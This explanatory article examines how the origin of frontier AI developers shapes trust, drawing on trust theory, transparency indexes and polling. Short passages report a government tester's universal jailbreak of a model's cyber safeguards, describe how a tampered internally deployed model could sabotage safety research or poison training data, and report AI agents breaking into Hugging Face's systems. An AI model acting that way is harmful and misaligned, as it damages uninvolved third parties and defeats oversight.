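# Trust in the Origins of Advanced AI Developers and Its Role in AI Governance

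## What it means to trust an AI developer

Trust in the origins of AI developers is the willingness of people and governments to rely on an advanced AI system because of the company that made it, the company's owners, the country where it is based and the laws that govern it. This trust matters for AI governance because few of the people who use or regulate the most capable systems can inspect how a company built them. Some governments respond with origin-based rules, which treat a model differently because of its developer's country or ownership. Others set shared standards, which are the same for every developer, and use outside checks to determine who meets them. People disagree about how far such checks could replace trust in the developer.

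A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. As of late 2026, most of the main ones are based in the United States or China. The American developers include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). The Chinese developers include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and several younger companies. Mistral, the best-known European developer, is French.

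### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust someone is to be willing to rely on them without being able to see or control everything they do. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust in terms of vulnerability. The person who trusts has something to lose, expects the other party to act in a certain way, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor that party. People can cooperate without taking this risk. An employee can work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Predictability isn't enough for trust either, since employees don't trust a boss with bad news if she predictably punishes whoever brings it. On this account, a government that licensed a foreign model only because its own inspectors watched every step of the training would be cooperating with the developer without trusting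 it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. A trustworthy party is competent, honest and well disposed. Either trust or trustworthiness can exist without the other. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, complains that public debate dwells on trust and neglects trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust, but the answers are poor evidence of who deserves it. Professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. Trustworthiness is also hard to observe because an untrustworthy party has to hide the fact for its deception to work. A survey that finds high trust in an AI developer therefore measures respondents' attitudes and does not establish that the developer deserves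 that trust.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier research on why one person trusts another and reduced the reasons to three. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* means that the other party keeps to a set of principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. A company that consistently pursued profit at any cost would have integrity only to someone who approved of that principle.

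Ability, integrity and benevolence all apply to AI developers, though imperfectly. Ability is specific to the task, so a company that trains excellent models may be bad at protecting them from theft. Integrity includes whether a developer keeps the commitments in its published safety policy. Judging benevolence requires asking whose good the developer has in mind, since it could care about its customers and its own government but be indifferent to everyone abroad.

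Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and Mayer and colleagues argue that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. In their example, a junior employee would be unwise to confess mistakes to a potential mentor who is skilled and honest but has no attachment to the employee. Ability without benevolence can be worse in an AI developer, because ability also increases the damage the developer could do, so greater skill is a reason to trust an ill-intentioned developer less.

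Two further parts of the model help to explain why origin matters. People differ in their general readiness to trust, and this disposition influences their trust most before they know anything about the other party. Early on, they can learn about the other party's integrity from its record and from third parties, but evidence of benevolence comes later, through their own dealings with it. Most people deal with an AI laboratory only through a chat window, so they stay at the early stage. A company's nationality may be the only thing they know about it, and it is at least plausible that they use it to judge whether the company is trustworthy.

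The 1995 model calls for caution here because it was deliberately limited to one person's trust in another within an organisation and doesn't cover trust as a wider social phenomenon. Companies have factions and states change governments, so the word "benevolent", which suits individuals, applies to them only loosely.

### The parts of a developer's origin

A developer's "origin" includes the country it works from, the company itself, the people who own it, and the government that can compel it. Alibaba shows how these can differ. It runs its business from Hangzhou, in eastern China, but its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. It listed its shares in New York in 2014 and in Hong Kong in 2019, so investors from many countries own part of it. Someone judging Alibaba by its ownership would consider it international, while someone asking which government could order its engineers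 to hand over data would consider it Chinese. A software firm choosing a model might ignore both and look at how well Alibaba's earlier models worked.

Trust in an AI developer can depend on its record, its ownership and the law that governs it. The record is evidence of ability and integrity. Ownership bears on benevolence, because it affects whose interests the managers serve. Governing law can override these considerations, since even a company of perfect integrity may have to obey a government order. This also applies to American developers when the person judging them lives in Germany or India.

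### Why outsiders have to rely on developers

Trust matters largely because outsiders mostly can't check AI developers' work for themselves, and training data is the clearest example. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 41, compared with 58 a year earlier. The criteria changed between the two editions, so the size of the fall is uncertain (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*). Companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power they trained with, and what happened once people used their models. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. This is a serious gap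 because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its openness. IBM and xAI, both American, are at opposite ends of the index, with scores of 95 and 14. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the same middle group as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Wan and colleagues found American companies only slightly more transparent than the others.

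The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Four of the five summaries they could review passed their assessment, including the one for Apertus, a Swiss public model, so the requirement can be met. But even full compliance would leave much undisclosed. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that describing only a dataset's contents hides the practices, standards and reasoning behind it. "Open" models, which anyone can download and run, also lack full disclosure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none that came with its full data recipe.

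Internal tests are even harder for outsiders to examine. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tried to break the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across the board. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. The safeguards may well have been sound, but the institute could not properly test the final version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. In September OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, notes that the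 company named no partner and set no terms of access.

Laboratories use their newest systems in their own research, sometimes well before anyone outside can use them. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely while still developing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that has unintended goals, or that somebody has tampered with, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code, or poison the data that trains its successor. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of such use. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what information about these deployments a developer should disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*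 (2026) contrasts AI developers with drug companies, which must file trial protocols and results with the American regulator before and during testing.

The part of an AI developer's work that outsiders cannot see may grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether laboratories would release models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

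### When relying is worth the risk

Outsiders can't avoid relying on developers to some degree, so it would help to know how much trustworthiness they should require. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from 1981–82, the sociologist James Coleman treated trusting someone as a bet. One of his examples is a shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon, needing £200,000 within half an hour to free his ship from a yard in Amsterdam. The manager arranged it in minutes without a contract. He knew what the bank could lose and had a rough idea of the future business it could gain, but he had to guess whether the shipowner would repay.

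The condition, which is also central to Coleman's later account of trust in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), says to rely on the other party when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the other party is trustworthy, G is the gain if it is, and L is the loss if it is not. The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. Rearranged, the condition is p > L / (G + L).

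Suppose a ministry would gain 10 units of benefit from relying on a developer's model if the developer is trustworthy and lose 90 if it isn't. If p is the probability that the developer is trustworthy, the ministry should rely on the model only if 10p > 90(1 − p), or p > 0.9. A probability of 0.8 is too low, because the expected gain is 8 and the expected loss is 18. If the possible loss rises to 990 and the gain stays the same, the threshold becomes 0.99.

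The arithmetic is sound, but it requires estimates that nobody has. Coleman observed that p is often the least known of the three quantities. Nobody can estimate the trustworthiness of an AI company to within a couple of percentage points, yet in the example 0.89 and 0.91 give opposite answers. The single p also combines incompetence and ill will, which call for different remedies. The party that wants to be trusted can also influence the other side's estimates. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing present the downside of recruiting friends and family as a benefit, until joining looks rational. AI developers, too, supply much of the information that others use to judge them.

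The condition also assumes that the trustor is indifferent to risk and loses nothing by declining to trust. A government facing an irreversible disaster has good reason to demand more than the break-even probability, because it would have no chance to make up the loss later. But a ministry that declines one developer usually has to buy from another or do without something useful, so it should compare trusting the developer with that alternative.

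A critic might be troubled most, in applying the formula to AI, that the person who places the bet need not be the one who loses it.

Coleman's banker risked his own bank's money, but much of the possible loss from advanced AI would fall on people who never chose to rely on its developers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, had no say in how OpenAI tested the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. Linford (2026) reports in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California has since sued OpenAI over 80 incidents of lost control, including that breach.

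Some philosophers object that if trust is only a favourable estimate of risk, it is no different from relying on an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray him. The objection has force as a point about what trust is, but a ministry deciding whether to buy a model can probably still use the risk-based definition.

### Three questions that surveys blur

Trust usually has three parts: one party trusts another *to do* something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Good survey questions specify what the other party is trusted to do. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of people said they trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These results don't show whether the same people would trust a doctor to manage their savings.

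Questions about trust in AI often leave vague what an actor is being trusted to do. "Do you trust this country on AI?" can refer to at least three kinds of trust. The first is trust in a country's AI *products* to work and to keep one's data safe. The second is trust in a country to *regulate* AI, which concerns its government's competence and motives and need not be related to what its companies make. The third is trust in some actor, such as a state, company or international body, to *shape advanced AI for the public good*. This depends heavily on the actor's benevolence and on conduct that nobody has yet had a chance to observe.

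Someone in Brazil might use a Chinese model every day because it is cheap and writes good code, but not want the Chinese government to set the rules for AI. She might also think well of European regulators without using any European models, and trust neither China nor Europe to decide what happens to much more powerful systems. If a survey asked her only one general question about each, readers could not tell which of these opinions her answers reflected.

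## Which countries, companies and overseers the public trusts

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted China, the United States, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively. They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none or not sure. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans.

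The median share of people with at least some trust was 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The median is the middle country's figure, so India, with more than a billion people, counts for no more than Hungary. The choice of countries therefore affects the results, especially for the EU, because nine of the 25 countries are EU members. Median trust in the EU was 54% among members and 48% among the rest. In eight countries outside the United States, including India, Israel, South Korea and Brazil, more people trusted the United States than the EU. Canadians, Australians and most western Europeans trusted the EU more by wide margins.

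The table gives the percentage with a lot of or some trust in eight of the countries, from the figures of Poushter and colleagues.

| | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
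| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Median of all 25 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Several countries differ from the overall pattern. Greeks trusted their own country less than they trusted China. Nigerians trusted all three foreign powers far more than their own country. More people trusted China than the United States in Indonesia, South Africa, Turkey, Mexico, Argentina and, by one point, Italy. But trust in China clearly exceeded distrust only in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia.

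Differences in how Pew conducted its interviews can't explain much of the difference. Pew interviewed people face to face in those four countries and six others, and mostly by telephone elsewhere, and people may be more polite about a foreign power in person. But Indians, Israelis and Turks also answered face to face, and far more of them distrusted China than trusted it.

It's less clear how much thought people gave their answers, and few in Kenya or India can have been comparing AI laws. In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI, yet 80% gave an opinion on whether the United States would regulate it effectively. In India, 35% had heard nothing and another 19% didn't answer that question, but 93% gave an opinion on whether India would regulate AI effectively.

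### How general opinion colours the answers

Many respondents probably relied on their overall opinion of each country. In Turkey, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For the EU in Poland, the figures were 61% and 17%. In all 25 countries surveyed, people who liked China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI.

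Trust varied with political views in a similar way. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% of people on the left. Among supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany, 43% trusted the EU, compared with 78% of other Germans. Age made the most difference to trust in China. In 19 countries, adults under 35 trusted China more than those over 50 did. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted it, compared with 21% of the older group. People who were excited about AI tended to trust every regulator more, including their own country, which may reflect the general readiness to trust that Mayer and colleagues described.

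Trust in one's own country also depends on who is in power. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country on AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did, two months into a Republican presidency. Such gaps can reverse quickly. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, asked Americans in 2024 and again in 2026 whether they trusted information from federal agencies at least moderately. The share who did rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Although that question wasn't about AI, it suggests that trust in "your country" partly reflects people's opinion of the current government, and that an election could change it even if regulators were no more or less skilled than before.

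General opinion of the United States and China has changed since Pew's AI survey. Pew polled 36 countries and territories between February and May 2026 and found that people viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of them, and the United States more favourably in only six (Michigan Public, 2026). The United States and Israel launched a war against Iran during the polling period. If trust in AI regulation still follows general opinion, the United States' ten-point lead over China in the 2025 medians has probably shrunk.

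That inference could be wrong, because a pattern among individuals needn't hold for whole countries. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that individuals who trust their government tend to be optimistic about its use of AI, but people in high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic than people elsewhere. The 2025 survey offers some support for the inference at the country level, since Indonesians and South Africans both liked China better than the United States and trusted it more on AI, but only repeating the AI question would settle whether the inference holds.

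The word "effectively" in Pew's question is also ambiguous. A Nigerian who trusts China to regulate AI effectively might mean that China will protect people like her, or only that the Chinese government is good at making companies obey. The second belief is about ability, so she could hold it and still think that China regulates for its own benefit. People seem to make this distinction about their own governments. The OECD found that they more readily believe that public-sector AI will improve services than that it will be fair, transparent and protective of personal information.

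### Two figures for American trust

In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States ranks last among the countries surveyed for trust in its own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31%, compared with a global average of 54%. Pew's figures differ, though the two sets can both be right. Pew found that 44% of Americans trust their country to regulate AI, and it ranked Greece last, at 22%.

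The AI Index took its numbers from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed a different set of countries from Pew. Singapore, which ranked highest in the Ipsos data at 81%, was not in Pew's survey. A country's rank depends on which others the pollster included, so "lowest of any country surveyed" applies only to the countries in that survey.

The questions' wording probably helps explain the 13-point difference between the two American figures, which the rank can't explain. Pew asked about the country and whether it would regulate "effectively", whereas the AI Index figure concerns the government and whether it will do so "responsibly". An American who has some faith in the courts, the states and the expertise of federal agencies but distrusts the administration might answer Pew more favorably. In Indonesia, the two surveys' results were almost the same, 76% and 74%, so the difference in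 wording doesn't seem to lower trust everywhere. It may have more effect where people separate their country from its present government, though the surveys' different dates and samples could also have contributed.

An American poll that worded the question a third way came closer to the lower figure. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether US government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. Two-thirds thought it certainly or probably would not. Most Democrats and independents shared this view, while Republicans were divided.

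### Trust in the models

These questions all concern governments as regulators, but Public First, a London consultancy, asked about the models people use. It polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and published the results in June 2026. GZERO Media (2026) lists the countries as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam.

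People trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Japan was the next most trusted source overall, just ahead of the United States. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Among people outside the United States, 19% did not trust American models.

Public First did not poll people in China, which may have affected the ranking. If people everywhere favour models from their own country, Japan and the United States gained an advantage over China from having their own citizens in the sample. The size of this advantage depends on whether Public First counted people's ratings of their own country in the overall scores.

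Japan's first place is odd, because none of the best-known frontier developers is Japanese. Few respondents outside Japan can have formed their opinion by using a Japanese model, so they were more likely judging the country itself. Polling in Australia, which was not among Public First's 15 countries, shows how strong Japan's reputation can be. In the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), about nine in ten Australians had at least some trust in Japan to act responsibly in the world, compared with about three in ten for the United States and about a quarter for China. If people elsewhere see Japan the same way, their trust in Japanese AI is based on a national record that has almost nothing to do with AI.

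China's results show that people can rate a country's ability highly without trusting it. In 11 of the 15 countries, people saw China as ahead of the United States in AI. The Next Web reports "a clear majority" in each of the 11, but Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, writes only that people there see China as the leader. Dahlkamp reports majorities for the United States in Japan, India, Vietnam and, narrowly, among Americans themselves. In Germany, 23% thought the United States was dominant. Some of the 11 results may therefore be pluralities, with many people undecided or naming neither country.

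Chinese models did not top the trust ranking, despite the belief that China leads in AI. More than three-quarters of respondents also thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. A trusted American or Japanese developer could send that data abroad as easily as a Chinese one.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of Americans surveyed rated how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI at six or more on a ten-point scale, and 38% chose ten. This question is closer than Public First's to the issue of who should shape advanced AI, though respondents' concern could be about jobs or military power as well as whether China would use AI for the public good.

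### Trust in AI companies

Americans are suspicious of China, but most don't trust their own AI companies either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September 2026, 45% of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. Only 24% had some trust or a lot, including 3% with a lot. Net trust, the share who trust minus the share who distrust, was −50 points.

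Americans seem to distrust AI companies' motives more than their competence. When CBS and YouGov asked why the companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these Americans doubt the companies' benevolence. Better models would do little to change their minds, and a model good enough to replace more workers might even increase the distrust.

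Young Americans are no more trusting when pollsters name individual leaders. Generation Lab polled 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 for CNBC on whether they trusted various technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names as fears over jobs* reports that most said no for every leader. Distrust was highest for Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, at 81%. It was about 76% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, about 74% for Google's Sundar Pichai and about 70% for OpenAI's Sam Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. Distrust was lowest for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, at 65%, with 35% trusting him.

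The order of the executives is weak evidence of whom the public trusts more. Nadella's two figures add up to 100%, so respondents with no opinion, including those who hadn't heard of an executive, apparently had to answer yes or no. People who don't recognise a name will plausibly answer no, which could be why Amodei, whose company has made safety its selling point, did worse than the much more famous Musk.

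Other pollsters ask about trust differently. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, explains that Morning Consult, which sells brand-tracking data to businesses, asks whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing" and lets them answer that they don't know. That wording is mostly about integrity. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asks Americans for an overall judgement without specifying a task. Percentages from these questions shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same thing.

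Distrust of technology companies crosses party lines much more than trust in governments does, according to a University of Southern California survey published the day before the November elections (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that party support also made little difference to opinions of AI companies in Britain.

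YouGov found that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 54% for energy utilities, 52% for arms manufacturers and 50% for Big Tech. Social media companies were more unpopular, at 64%, and tobacco and gambling companies were the most unpopular. Google and Meta could count as both AI companies and Big Tech, so the nine-point difference between the two categories suggests that the label "AI" itself makes people view a company somewhat less favourably. An unfavourable opinion is not the same as distrust, however. Some Britons cited AI's effect on the environment as a reason for their feelings about it, and a person can dislike a company's electricity use but believe its safety reports.

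### Who should oversee the companies

Because trust in AI companies is low and trust in governments is partisan, outside experts are an appealing alternative. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, followed with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21%. Another 17% trusted none of the options.

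Although independent experts came first, just over half of respondents left them out of their three choices. Navigator also publishes advice on political messages, so it isn't a disinterested pollster, and the framing of its list deserves some caution. But its finding that 66% of Americans wanted more AI regulation is close to the result of an academic survey. In that survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports. The share was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans. About a quarter of the whole sample thought the level of regulation was about right.

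The format of a poll question can change which overseer the public prefers. Among Generation Lab's respondents, all under 35, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body and only 8% wanted no regulation. In Annenberg's sample, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states. These results are compatible with CBS's finding that two-thirds of respondents thought government policy wouldn't ensure appropriate use, because people can think a government ought to regulate AI without expecting it to do so well.

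Support for independent standards is much stronger than support for any particular regulator. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require companies developing AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. This suggests that most Americans would not rely on developers' own assurances that their AI is safe.

The question's wording is a good reason not to take the 86% at face value. The words "independent" and "safety" both encourage agreement. The question didn't specify who would write the standards or check compliance, and people who agree on a standard in principle could disagree about whether a federal agency, a private auditor or a foreign inspector should enforce it. The only drawback it mentioned was slower development, which many Americans don't regard as a drawback. When Quinnipiac asked separately about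 pace, 30% thought that US companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety and 47% wanted them to slow down, so a standard that delays new models would have a benefit for 77%.

A harder test of support for strict standards would be to tell people that the standards might let China take the lead. The RAND figures show that this would trouble many of the same people. If 86% of adults support the standards and 72% would be considerably worried by a Chinese lead, at least 86 + 72 − 100 = 58% must be in both groups. This is only a rough guide, because the surveys were separate and public opinion may have changed between them. But probably more than half of Americans both support strict standards and would worry about a Chinese lead, two preferences that politicians often present as incompatible. Neither poll shows which one they would give up.

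### Using what one distrusts

Many people who distrust AI still use it. In Public First's poll, most of those who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In an international survey by Ipsos (2026), a strong majority of people, including two in three of those under 35, didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that in a March survey, 51% of US adults used AI to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.

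Coleman's condition suggests that people can sincerely distrust AI and still use it, because they need little confidence in it when the possible loss is small compared with the gain. Suppose a good draft of a routine letter saves a person 9 units of trouble and a bad one adds 1, because she reads it before sending it. She should use the model if she thinks it has a better than one-in-ten chance of writing a good draft, and she could still fairly tell a pollster that she doesn't trust it. But she might demand near certainty before letting the model handle her medical care or allowing its developer to test dangerous systems without supervision. In the March poll, 81% of Americans wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI could outperform a human.

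Using an AI product is therefore poor evidence that people trust its developer, and people who distrust a developer won't necessarily stop buying from it. An AI company could gain customers for years while losing public trust. Some of those customers also have little choice. Because most of the best-known chatbots are American, a German who distrusts the United States has to choose between using one, using a Chinese model and doing without.

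Use and opinion are still related. In Britain, daily users were the only group in which more people liked AI companies (41%) than disliked them (34%). Unfavourable views became more common as use fell, rising from 52% among weekly users to 76% among people who had never used AI. These figures support YouGov's conclusion that more use goes with better opinions, but the poll can't show which causes which. Experience may reassure people, or those who already dislike the companies may avoid AI. Reassurance seems an incomplete explanation, because 69% of former users had an unfavourable view despite having used AI.

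Support for more oversight also extends to people who use AI often and people who are optimistic about it. Among frequent users in Navigator's October survey, 62% wanted more regulation, slightly below the national figure. Annenberg found that 43% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive thought the government had done too little.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion

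The second half of 2026 brought well-publicised failures of control, beginning in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A single poll can't show that these failures caused September's 74% distrust, because distrust may have been just as high in the spring. Only a question asked in the same words before and after July can show a change.

Quinnipiac repeated one such question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose clearly from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September, after the incidents. The March survey of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September survey was about as precise, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2), so the two-point fall is not evidence that opinion changed.

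Public First's yearly polls also show that much of the souring happened before July. In 2024, 39% of Americans expected AI to make society better and 34% expected it to make society worse. In 2025 the shares were 40% and 36%, and in the 2026 poll, which Dahlkamp reported in June, they were 31% and 40%. Respondents in 2026 worried most about misinformation, deepfakes and jobs. Morning Consult's comparison of trust in AI brands stops in April 2026, so it also predates the summer's events.

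In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans wanting more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, but those two readings are too far apart to link the rise to the summer's incidents. Navigator asked about priorities more often. The share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on went from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Most of that growth came after July, which is consistent with the incidents having pushed AI up the political agenda. However, an election campaign was also under way, and the polls can't show how much of the growth was due to each.

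Neither the harm question nor the priorities question measures trust. A person may have expected AI to do harm long before July and learned from the break-in only that the problem was urgent. She would answer Quinnipiac's harm question as before and change her answer to Navigator's priorities question. Neither answer would show whether her trust in OpenAI had fallen or had already been too low to fall much further.

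## Which governments and companies AI experts trust

AI researchers are better placed than most poll respondents to judge the organisations that develop AI, because they read the companies' papers and many have worked for one of the companies or taught people who do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of whom they trust. It reports an autumn 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 524 of whom took part (a 17% response rate). Respondents rated how far they trusted various actors to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (the most trust). Pew's later question, about regulating AI effectively, was narrower.

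### The ranking in 2019

AI experts trusted scientific organisations and intergovernmental bodies most. The EU averaged 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, both above the scale's midpoint of 1.5. Most Western technology companies ranked in the middle. Experts trusted Chinese technology companies, Facebook and national militaries least, and the US military averaged 0.73.

This order probably reflects whose interests respondents thought each actor would serve. Technical ability can't explain it, because the big technology companies employed many of the field's best researchers, while neither the EU nor the UN had built advanced AI and the EU had not yet proposed its AI Act. Scientific societies don't answer to shareholders or fight wars. Respondents may also have trusted them more because some, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, consist of AI researchers,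 so respondents were partly rating their own profession.

Facebook answered to the same government and laws as the other big American technology companies, so its country can't explain why researchers trusted it less than them. The most likely reason is its own record. The American public also distrusted Facebook. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018, soon after the scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and Facebook users' data. Facebook was the least trusted actor, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it at all. The scandal wasn't the only cause, since a pilot survey in July 2017 had already found much lower confidence in Facebook than in other actors.

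The low trust in Chinese companies is harder to explain. These companies scored low as a group, so researchers could have been reacting to the companies' conduct, to Chinese law or to China in general.

Researchers' trust also varied with the country where they had taken their undergraduate degree, even though they shared a technical literature and attended the same conferences. A researcher who studied in Beijing may have former classmates at a Chinese company and know more about how it behaves, or may simply think better of institutions from a familiar place. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

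An average "expert" score depends on where the experts come from. Suppose researchers who had studied in China gave a Chinese company a score of 2 and everyone else gave it 0.8. The company's average would be 0.92 if one respondent in ten had studied in China and 1.28 if four in ten had, even though nobody's opinion was different.

### Researchers compared with the American public

Zhang and colleagues compared their results with the 2018 survey of the American public. The two groups disagreed most about the US military, which researchers scored at 0.73 and the public at 1.56, and the UN, which researchers scored at 1.74 and the public at 1.06. Researchers trusted the UN more than the military, the reverse of the public's ranking.

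Researchers may trust the US military less than the public does for reasons other than their knowledge of AI. The public sample was entirely American, so respondents were rating their own country's armed forces. The researchers had studied in many countries, and someone from France or India has less reason to expect the US military to act in their interest. The questions also differed. Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about confidence in actors to *develop* AI and to *manage* it in the public's interest. The 49% of Americans who had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military were answering the question about developing AI, which is closer to a judgement of ability.

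The public and the researchers both ranked Facebook at or near the bottom for trust. The public trusted university researchers most, at 50%, and had more confidence in technology companies (41%) than in the federal government (26%) to manage AI.

Americans gave every big company they rated by name a lower score than "tech companies" in general. An actor's position in any such ranking can therefore depend on whether the question names it or describes a category. Familiarity also matters, since about one in five members of the public answered "don't know" about lesser-known bodies such as scientific associations, which most AI researchers could judge from experience.

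In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 results, people's trust in the various actors didn't predict whether they supported developing AI, which complicates the idea that trust determines what people want done about it. In earlier research on genetically modified food, by contrast, people who trusted scientists and regulators were more willing to accept the technology.

### Newer evidence

The trust scores for individual actors date from 2019, before Anthropic existed and three years before ChatGPT was released. The 2018 public survey presented OpenAI as an example of a non-profit organisation. Few people would describe it that way now that it sells one of the world's best-known commercial products. Researchers who trusted OpenAI in 2019 may have done so because it was small and said it wasn't working for profit, so their scores can't be carried over to the present company.

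No survey since 2024 appears to have repeated the question for individual companies and governments, so it is unclear how much researchers now trust OpenAI compared with DeepSeek, or the EU compared with the United States. Newer surveys do give some indication of experts' opinions of companies and governments in general.

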